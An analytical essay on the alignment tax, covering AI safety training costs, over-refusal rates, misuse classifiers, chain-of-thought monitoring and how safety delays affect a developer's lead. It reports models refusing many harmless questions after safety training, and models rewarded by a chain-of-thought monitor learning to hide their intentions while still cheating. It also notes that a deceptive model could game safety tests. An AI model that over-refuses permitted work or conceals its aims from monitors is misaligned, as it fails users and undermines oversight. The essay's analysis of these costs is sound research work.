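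Much of the safety cost was in refusals of harmless questions. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 per cent of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, before safety training and 47.7 per cent afterwards. Adding harmless questions to the training lowered this to 22.3 per cent, but the model's score on two safety tests also fell from 99.0 to 96.1. The reasoning scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.7 per cent, because the safety results reported with those scores match that version's. The small reasoning loss and the lower refusal rate may therefore belong to different versions of the model. People ask such questions much less often in ordinary use than in these tests, so customers would see far fewer refusals.

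Training on the same safety data can lower a model's test scores by very different amounts. Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the STAR-1 safety dataset and tested it on MATH500. The score fell from 81.4 to 54.3 in Xie's experiment, but only from 92.8 to 90.4 in Sun's. The models and training settings differed, and a developer with more skill or more time to experiment might do better than either.

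Reviews of this research disagree about whether a loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax, and concludes from earlier papers that remedies reduce the loss but leave a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some usefulness must be lost. The results from 2026 support that advice, because some models lost no reasoning ability and measuring only reasoning would have missed their refusals.

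### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A developer can also have a second AI read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs that the model is planning to cheat or cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. But the developer may have to give something up to keep the reasoning informative, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

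An OpenAI paper from March 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, describes an alignment tax in which the developer gives up an improvement to its model. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent to a monitor at first makes the model both more capable and better behaved. If developers push too hard, the model learns to hide its intentions and still cheats at a significant rate. Because it is difficult to tell when this has happened, developers may have to avoid such rewards altogether and accept a less capable and less well-behaved model than they could have trained.

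In December, OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues described another way to trade computing for safety in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 95 per cent scores 0.76, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The researchers found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model can roughly match the larger one's ability, though it may be slightly less capable, and it needs more computing for each answer.

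A developer can choose to use this extra computing after training, and only for the tasks where monitoring matters most. Doing so need not delay the next model unless it takes computing away from research. Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models did not make the models' reasoning much harder to monitor, so developers have not yet had to give up that kind of training to keep the reasoning readable.

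### The running cost of misuse filters

Anthropic has published running costs for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, AI systems that check conversations with its Claude models and block help with things such as chemical weapons. The classifiers guard against dangerous users but not against a model with dangerous aims of its own, so their cost is only part of what a careful developer would have to spend on safety.

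An early prototype of the safeguard refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The next version reduced both problems, but it still increased computing by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that these drawbacks limited how widely the company could use the safeguard. Christiano and others had feared that the alignment tax would keep effective safeguards from being used everywhere, as happened here.

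The filters also affected some users much more than the average suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 per cent of the much harder ones in GPQA. A chemist could therefore have found the model badly impaired while most customers noticed nothing. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer questions.

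The version that followed needs far less computing because it doesn't examine every conversation equally closely. A simple probe first reads the internal signals that Claude produces anyway as it writes, which takes almost no extra computing. Only suspicious conversations go on to a check that needs more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent. The system was also harder to defeat than the earlier version. During a month of use, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, or about 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million under the earlier version.

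The safety cost rose again with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block more borderline requests than it had for earlier models. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew many legitimate biology questions would go to a less capable model instead. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because it could then release Fable 5 to people in other fields.

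Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports Anthropic's early estimate that the filters sent a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent of requests, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocked requests were presumably harmful.

Independent tests give some idea of the performance lost to safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards interfered with such tests, and that Fable 5's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions, which cover graduate-level science, fell from 93 to 56 per cent. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer and more varied tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable 5 did itself, 17.6 per cent on tasks the filters diverted to a weaker model, and 22.0 per cent overall. If the overall figure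 is a simple average, the filters diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks. If those tasks were as hard as the rest, the filters lowered the overall pass rate by less than a percentage point, a much smaller loss than on the GPQA questions.

Anthropic released one model in two forms, which allows a cleaner comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with its ordinary safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the same model with the lighter safeguards that Anthropic gives to trusted users, scored 60.9 per cent, as Logan Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Going from the lighter safeguards to the ordinary ones therefore lowered the score by 5.1 points. The drop could be larger if measured against the model with no safeguards.

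These figures are relevant to θ, Jensen and colleagues' measure of how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Better engineering cut the cost of the filters by more than 90 per cent, but Anthropic then wanted stricter filters for a more capable model. This is some evidence that θ is not very low, at least for misuse. But it comes from one company, which may have been overcautious at first and could relax the filters later.

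### Turning lost performance into extra computing

A filter adds a percentage to the computing a model uses, while safety training lowers its test scores. Leike suggested a way to express the lower scores as a percentage of computing too. If an aligned model scores lower than an unaligned one, the developer can give it more computing when it answers questions until the scores match. If it needs T per cent more, the alignment tax is T per cent.

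A simple way to use more computing is to have the model produce several answers and keep the best. Always taking the better of two answers doubles the work, which is a 100 per cent tax. Leike calculates a 40 per cent tax for taking the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks (4 × 10 per cent), but this includes the one answer the developer would have had to produce anyway. Counting only the three extra answers, as in the first example, gives a 30 per cent tax.

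Huang and colleagues' results show how the conversion works on a real loss. After DirectRefusal training, their model answered 48.8 per cent of MATH500 questions correctly, compared with 91.6 per cent before. Suppose that every question is equally hard, each attempt is independent, and someone can always recognise a correct answer. With four attempts, the model would find at least one correct answer

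1 − (1 − 0.488)⁴ ≈ 93 per cent

of the time, and with three attempts only 87 per cent. It would need four attempts to catch up, which is a 300 per cent tax. The real figure would be higher, because a model that fails a difficult problem once will often fail it again. And if a model always refuses a harmless question, no amount of extra computing will recover the answer, so the conversion doesn't work for refusals.

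Leike thought that even a 10 per cent tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. By that standard, the 23.7 per cent overhead of Anthropic's earlier filters was too high and the later 1 per cent is acceptable. The standard is more relevant to keeping customers than to keeping a lead in development. As Gan's model illustrated, a laboratory can take computing power from its customers without delaying its research, if it can bear the lost revenue.

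### Can safety pay for itself?

Some safety methods make a model more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt them. LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax lists two posts whose titles imply opposite views on how much safety methods can do this. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published *The case for a negative alignment tax* in 2024. The researcher Steven Byrnes published *Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI* in 2021.

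InstructGPT provides the best-known evidence for a negative tax. Contractors who compared answers preferred those of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Contractors whose judgements were not used in training had similar preferences.

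Those were hired judges, but Leike says most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. He thinks they probably would have preferred it even if OpenAI had used a lot of extra computing to train the untuned models. If so, customers were getting something that the standard tests didn't measure, and the lost points on translation mattered little to most of them. Bai and colleagues also saw little reason for anyone to deploy a model without such training.

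But a reckless rival would fine-tune its model too, so a better way to measure what a developer gives up by being cautious is to compare a model trained only to be helpful with one trained to be both helpful and harmless. Anthropic built both kinds in 2022. The model trained for both remained very helpful and was much less harmful, while people could easily get the helpful-only model to misbehave. This is better evidence that a developer can make a model safer without losing much helpfulness, although the harms were things like offensive language and advice on crime.

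Leike also gives a contrasting example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. He adds that the products differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the reason.

A "dial" in Byrnes's sense is a setting that a developer can turn towards either safety or capability. For example, a company that uses AI agents can have a person approve every action, only the most important ones, or none. The agents will finish sooner if they don't have to wait for approval, however good they are. The width of the safety margin in Fable 5's filters is another dial. So is the amount of harmless material in Sun and colleagues' training data. Adding this material reduced false refusals but also lowered the safety score.

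Both sides can be right, because a safety method can raise a model's value overall even if the last part of it lowers that value. Suppose an untuned model is worth 60 to customers. Safety training raises this to 80, and a stricter setting, which prevents a few more disasters, lowers it to 75. Compared with the untuned model, the strict version has a negative tax of 15. But a rival will use the setting worth 80, so the careful developer is 5 behind and needs a lead to make up the difference.

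Better methods can reduce that difference. Anthropic's newer filters were cheaper to run, more accurate and harder to defeat than its older ones, though the company still had to decide how strict to make them. Measurements cover only the methods people have tried, so they can't prove that developers will always face this tradeoff. But nobody has shown a safety method for which extra strictness never has a downside, so Byrnes's position looks more likely for the hardest cases.

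### Methods that nobody has priced

All these figures come from applying today's methods to today's models. Leike, who did much to popularise such measurements, warned that developers won't be able to align much more capable models with the same techniques. Human feedback depends on people telling good answers from bad ones. When models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need other AI systems to help, and the tools for doing this well didn't exist when he wrote. Ouyang and colleagues likewise acknowledged that work on current models doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

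Teaching a model to refuse may take unusually little training. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. This would explain why a few minutes of training can have such a large effect. But this is no reason to expect that developers could remove a hidden aim as quickly, since the model may have no better aim to activate and they might not know what to look for.

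The tests reflect the same limited goal. Most count how often a model gives harmful answers to questions that people wrote to provoke such answers. A model that intended to deceive its developers could refuse every question and get a perfect safety score. Making sure a model has no such intention might take years of research or a different kind of AI.

A safety cost that is small now could grow large if the technology changes. Keeping a model's reasoning readable requires little sacrifice at present, partly because the best models already reason in words. Guan and colleagues mention possible new designs that don't use a written chain of thought. If such a design were much more capable, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning would have to forgo all of that advantage while its rivals took it.

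## How long are leads, and how much of one does a delay use up?

In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He knows what Anthropic has built but not released, but he can only guess what his rivals have. He was also arguing that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and a delay looks like a bigger sacrifice when the race is close. Public test scores offer a check on his figures.

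### Turning test scores into months

The research group Epoch AI merges the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A gap in points therefore converts into time as

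months = points × 12/14.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The 5-point gap corresponds to about 4.3 months, which fits Amodei's "few months". Anthropic's lead lasted eight days, because by 17 November OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described them as the two models at the top of the index.

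The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about 3 points either side of its score, and a 3-point difference corresponds to more than two and a half months. Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166. At that score, Fable 5.2's lead would have been almost seven months instead of four.

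The index also gives a wider view of the field. These were the best scores of several companies at the end of July 2026, with the gaps converted at the trend rate:

| Company | Best model by then | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
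| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |

Amodei's description fits Anthropic and OpenAI, which were too close to separate. It fits the other American companies less well, since three of them were about seven months behind and a Chinese company was ahead of all three. Part of Google's gap came from timing, because its best model was already five months old. But a delay for safety has to be compared with the lead over the nearest rival, and Anthropic led OpenAI by less than a month.

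Amodei's range for China also looks reasonable. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Kimi K3's lag was near the bottom of that range when it came out.

The gap looks much smaller on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model at that time was 7.7 points, or six and a half months, behind. These findings are consistent, because how many months a 2.7 per cent gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising.

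Which model leads can also depend on the skill. When GPT-6 Astra took first place overall, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points, but Lee found it 3 points behind on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. A developer trying to automate AI research probably gets more from a lead in programming than from one in mathematics. It also needs models that can do a researcher's job, which takes more than scoring well on benchmarks. Hong tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

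### Release dates and hidden models

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so public capability rises in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that this makes gaps in time hard to measure, because a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leading model's score exactly. Kimi K3, for example, scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July. The best American score had jumped from 156.2, set by GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, to 158.6, set by GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex overstates the gap at 5.3 months, and counting from GPT-5.4 Pro understates it at 4.4 months. The article recommends fitting a smooth line to each side's scores and measuring the distance between the lines.

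The choice of method can matter more than it does here. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind closed models on average since January, with an average gap of 8 points. At the long-run trend rate, scores take almost seven months to rise 8 points. The four-month and 8-point figures are consistent only if scores were rising by about 24 points a year, so the frontier may have been moving faster than its long-run trend.

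Measuring at the wrong moment can mislead even more. In November, Fable 5.2 was almost 17 points ahead of Kimi K3, or 14 months on the trend. But Chinese developers had released newer models by then, and most of those 14 months came from comparing a November model with a July one. Release timing also explains Anthropic's eight-day lead over OpenAI. OpenAI had presumably been working on GPT-6.2 Astra for months, rather than doing four months of research in eight days, and the two companies were probably about level the whole time.

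A company's releases are also a poor guide to what it has built. Suppose that two companies release equally good models on the same day, but the first finished training one month earlier and the second five months earlier. They look level, but the second is four months ahead. This matters most for careful companies. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, which delayed some launches. Anthropic's public scores may therefore understate its lead, and the more time it spends on safety before a release, the more they understate it.

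Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build a successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. The rule is meant to help everyone learn about alignment from the newest models, but it would also make leads easier to see and stop a company from building up a long one in private. The leader would be at a disadvantage because rivals could start learning from the model's answers much sooner.

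### What a takeoff does to a lead

According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead contains six months of progress at the old rate. Across METR's range, the figure is between about four and nine months.

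Whether faster progress makes a lead larger or smaller depends on whether the lead is measured in time or capability. If the rate of progress doubles, a three-month lead represents twice as much capability, but a rival can close a 5-point lead in half the time. Anthropic's scores rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which is 28 points a year, or twice the trend. At that rate, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead was worth about two months, rather than the four it would be worth at the trend rate. But Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point, so the trend may not have changed that much.

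The lead in months may not change when AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and has just built a model that doubles the speed of its research. The rival is still working at the old speed, so the gap in capability widens at first. After three months, the rival builds a similar model and doubles its speed too. From then on the rival stays three months behind, but that gap now equals six months of progress at the old rate.

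The wider gap in capability helps with safety only if safety work speeds up too. Some of that work can't, such as observing a model for weeks to see whether it behaves differently over a long task. A three-month lead still leaves only three months for such observation, even though the models that need it have improved by six months' worth.

### How rivals shorten a lead

A follower can avoid repeating some of the leader's work, for example by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, and that these companies have started to fall behind as a result. This is an outsider's reading, but if it is right, part of the American lead depends on defences that could fail.

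Theft could remove a lead much faster. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights. A rival with only the recipe would still need months to train a model, but one with the weights could run the leader's model straight away. It might then fall behind again because it would have fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

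Publication also passes the leader's work to its rivals, sometimes intentionally. Amodei wants other companies to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic loses little when they do, since the methods reduce the alignment tax for everyone. But publishing a better way to train a model saves rivals the time that the leader spent finding it. Companies that publish their models' weights give away the most. A newcomer with enough computing power can download one of the best open-weight models and start about four months behind, by Epoch AI's estimate, so no company can count on being years ahead of everyone.

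### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Johnson reports that Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks and that Amodei may postpone it again if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

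Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. But Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project expects the delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The group found that the 14-day wait would have a much larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

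| What the developer delays | What arrives later | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Research use of new models, by 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Research use of new models, by 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Research use of new models, by 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
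| Research use of new models, by 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Research use of new models, by 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Research use of new models, by 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait uses up more of a company's lead than a six-week delay to a pretraining run, because the company repeats the wait with every important model but delays the run only once.

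### Why the research hardly slows down

Gould and Bostock explain that during a wait, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose a new model would make research twice as fast. In a 14-day wait, the researchers do 14 days of work at the old speed, which the new model would have let them do in seven. The company has lost seven days. If the new model would speed up research by only a tenth, the company loses little more than a day. In general,

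days lost = days waited × (1 − old speed/new speed).

These losses add up over a takeoff. Suppose research eventually becomes eight times as fast. If one new model provides the whole improvement, a single 14-day wait costs 12 days. If three models in turn each double the speed, the three waits cost 21 days. And if the improvement comes in a great many small steps, each with its own wait, the total approaches

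14 × ln(8) ≈ 29 days.

This helps explain why the delays in the table are longer for later milestones. By the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work, it has sped up research much more than it had when it first took over AI research, so more waits have taken effect. The total delay also depends on which models have to wait. Lifland says the group's figures for a 60-to-90-day wait generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it may delay the company less than a 14-day wait at every small step would.

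The pretraining delay uses up so little of the lead for a similar reason. While the run waits, researchers can keep improving training methods and working with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover. The company mainly loses the use of the new model for six weeks. By the formula above, a loss of two to three days implies that the new model would have made research 5 to 8 per cent faster during those weeks. If the model would have doubled the speed of research, the delay would use up 21 days, and it would use up the full six weeks only if research stopped.

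Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the delay slows Anthropic down at all. The company may have just finished pretraining other models and be ready to use its computing power to fine-tune them, in which case six weeks would be a normal gap between runs. Outsiders can't rule this out. The staff transfers are better evidence of a sacrifice, because 100 people who would otherwise be making the models more capable are now doing something else. The estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay, so all of the company's measures together probably set it back further.

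### How far to trust the estimates

Gould and Bostock's results are broadly in line with Lifland's. Their delays are longer, mainly because superintelligence is a later milestone. But they aren't an independent check, because both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, and any mistake in how that model represents AI's contribution to research would affect both.

The forecasting model was recently wrong in this way. Lifland and colleagues say METR's estimate implies that AI alone is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In forecasts less than three months old, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If new AI models help research more than the group assumed, going without one for two weeks also sets research back more, and a version of the forecasting model that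 keeps the old assumption would underestimate the delays. But METR's figure is a rough estimate, so the error could be smaller than it seems.

The dates of the milestones are also far less certain than the effect of a delay on them. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers. One gave a median of February 2027, and another gave mid-2028. A two-week delay is very small compared with that range. Forecasters can measure the delay by running their model with and without the wait, but nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether it happened, because only one of those cases will occur.

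The ranking of the delays is more reliable than the estimated number of days. Only very different assumptions about AI research would make a one-off pretraining delay use up more of a lead than a wait that applies to every new model, or make either use up as much as a complete stop.

### What the lost days pay for

If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic can delay a pretraining run by six weeks and lose only about 3 per cent of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait would use up between 15 and 31 per cent of that lead, depending on the milestone. The commercial cost could be higher, because releasing the next model six weeks late would give OpenAI up to six more weeks to sell something better, whatever happens to the two companies' research. Amodei's phrase "very substantial" is easier to defend as a description of this commercial cost.

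But the delay uses up little of the lead for the same reason that it gains little time. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, governments and alignment researchers elsewhere have only two or three more days to prepare. Even the 60-day wait gains only about four months before superintelligence. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hopes to gain. Whether a year or two would be enough is disputed.

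The weeks can still be useful, because safety depends on the work done in them as well as the date they end. If the 100 people whom Anthropic moved spend six weeks on alignment, they do more than 11 person-years of work. The next model could be better aligned and its weights better protected, even though its successors arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. On that view, six weeks of safety work is well worth losing two or three days of lead. But some problems take a long time to solve however many people work on them, and a developer facing one of those needs to delay the dangerous capability itself.

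Security may be the best use of the time, since it also protects the lead. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals, and theft of its weights would erase the whole lead. If better security delays the company by the full six weeks, it has to reduce the chance of theft by at least 15 percentage points to save more of the lead, on average, than it uses up. If it delays the company by two or three days, a reduction of about 1 percentage point is enough.

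A developer that wants to postpone the danger has to slow research itself. One option is to wait much longer before using new AI systems for research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions an AI Futures Project idea that would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Another option is to limit the computing power used for research, which affects the work directly instead of withholding a slightly better tool. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to such limits but more enthusiastic about blocking the training and release of models whose safeguards have not kept up, because blocking them rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers limits on computing power.

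annawang's proposal lets training continue and blocks only the use of a new model inside the company, apart from safety tests, for a set number of days after the developer registers it with an auditor. A rule that stopped training would have the same weakness as Anthropic's pretraining delay, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime and capability could jump when training resumed. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, since each submission would hold up their work.

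### Delays that bind rivals too

All of these losses depend on one developer slowing down while its rivals carry on. RogerDearnaley says OpenAI also had to slow down by about six weeks this autumn because of safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost no ground to its closest rival, whatever the delay did to its own research.

A law could produce the same result deliberately. If every American company had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, each would reach full automation of AI research about two months later without losing any lead to the others. Patel also wants the waiting period to apply to the whole industry.

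Chinese developers would not have to follow an American law, so the American lead over them could shrink. If they kept going at full speed, a wait of 60 to 90 days would bring them about two months closer by the time American companies automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months closer by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. A loss of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of the lead if it is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates. The loss would be smaller if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, as Kokotajlo believes.

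Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also slow China down in other ways, such as restricting its access to chips. This is fairly safe to say of the 14-day wait, because the resulting four-week delay is at most a sixth of the lead Amodei describes. For a 90-day wait, it depends on which end of his range is right, since a 12-month lead would shrink to seven months by the white-collar milestone and a 6-month lead would shrink to one.

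## Is there one alignment tax, or several different costs?

A waiting period delays a developer by a known number of days, so it is easy to compare with a lead. Other safety measures require money or computing power, or lose customers, and some may need years of research that more money cannot speed up. Several writers have divided the alignment tax into parts for this reason, and some of their divisions cast doubt on whether a developer can compare the total with its lead.

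### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three costs. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and a version aligned enough to use.

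Leike's figures from around the start of 2023 show that these costs can change separately. He put the development tax on InstructGPT at 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's cost, but most of the work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If the work cost 10 per cent of GPT-3's budget, it would cost 1 per cent of the budget of a model ten times as expensive. In practice, Leike expected companies to put more effort into aligning their costlier models. The time-to-deployment tax fell for a different reason. OpenAI needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, but could later do the same work in three by reusing much of the data and code.

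A six-month lead would easily have covered the three months, but not the nine. Even a reckless rival, though, would have done some of the same work to make its model usable.

| Kind of cost | Example | What pays for it | When a lead in time helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance tax | The model refuses some legitimate requests | Lost customers, or more computing for each answer | When the lead has also made the model more capable than its rivals |
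| Development tax | Researchers, human feedback, extra training runs | Money and staff | When the company can use the extra months to raise money |
| Time-to-deployment tax | Months of testing before release | Calendar time | Always |

Suppose one company is six months ahead but short of money, and another is rich but level with its nearest rival. A safety method that needs $2 billion of computing and no extra time suits only the rich company, while one that needs four months of watching the model at work and hardly any money suits only the leader. Neither company could work out from a single figure for the alignment tax whether a method suited it.

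The best argument for treating these costs as a single tax is that companies trade one for another all the time. They hire people to save weeks, and they can make up for lost performance with extra computing. A developer could therefore convert every cost into months of delay and compare the total with its lead. This works as long as the exchange rates hold, which they probably do for small amounts. It is harder when a company has plenty of money but nothing to spend it on that would save time.

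Whether a developer's lead is the right measure of how large an alignment tax it can bear also depends on what decides the race. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it about as soon.

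Kokotajlo then imagines a future in which the first system to pass a certain level improves so fast that its owners gain control of everything. A project loses if it finishes 100 days after its rival, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. In another future, billions of AI agents take over the economy across several decades. The most popular designs shape the future, so a system's price and ability matter a great deal and its finishing date hardly matters. A six-month lead would be worth very little there, while a safeguard that made every action 10 per cent more expensive could slowly drive a careful company out of business. In a third, rival factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the side with the best AI advisers wins even if those advisers are expensive.

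The same safety method can do well in one of these futures and badly in another. Kokotajlo gave two examples, as quick illustrations rather than forecasts. He guessed that training a state-of-the-art AI to have human values would take a long time to get right but add little expense and barely reduce performance, which would suit the gradual future but fail in the sudden one. He guessed that Christiano's amplification would be ready sooner but produce a weaker and more expensive system, which might be good enough in the sudden future.

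The plans for using a lead mostly assume that time is the main constraint. But a frontier developer also has to sell its models until the decisive moment, so cost and performance can matter even if that moment comes suddenly.

### Paying for AI to do the research

Leike thinks that people could tolerate a very large performance tax in AI systems that do alignment research, because nobody is selling those systems and no customer can leave for a better one. Suppose the alignment work for each new model would cost 1 per cent of the model's development budget without any tax. If aligned AI needs 1,000 per cent more computing to do that work, the cost is

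1% × (1 + 10) = 11% of the budget.

A tax that would ruin a commercial product adds only about a tenth to the cost of developing the next model.

Leike adds the condition that the tax mustn't rise much from one generation to the next. If the following generation of AI researchers needed 11 times as much computing again, the work would take 121 per cent of that model's budget.

The tax matters even less if one discovery would solve alignment for good. People would then need to raise enough money for it before it's too late. If they could raise $200 billion, and the work would cost $1 billion without a tax, they could still afford it at 100 times the price. But Leike thinks delays still matter. If alignment research can't keep up with AI capabilities, developers have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate.

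Experiments at Anthropic suggest that money, at least, is not much of an obstacle. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The researchers scored each method on a scale where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

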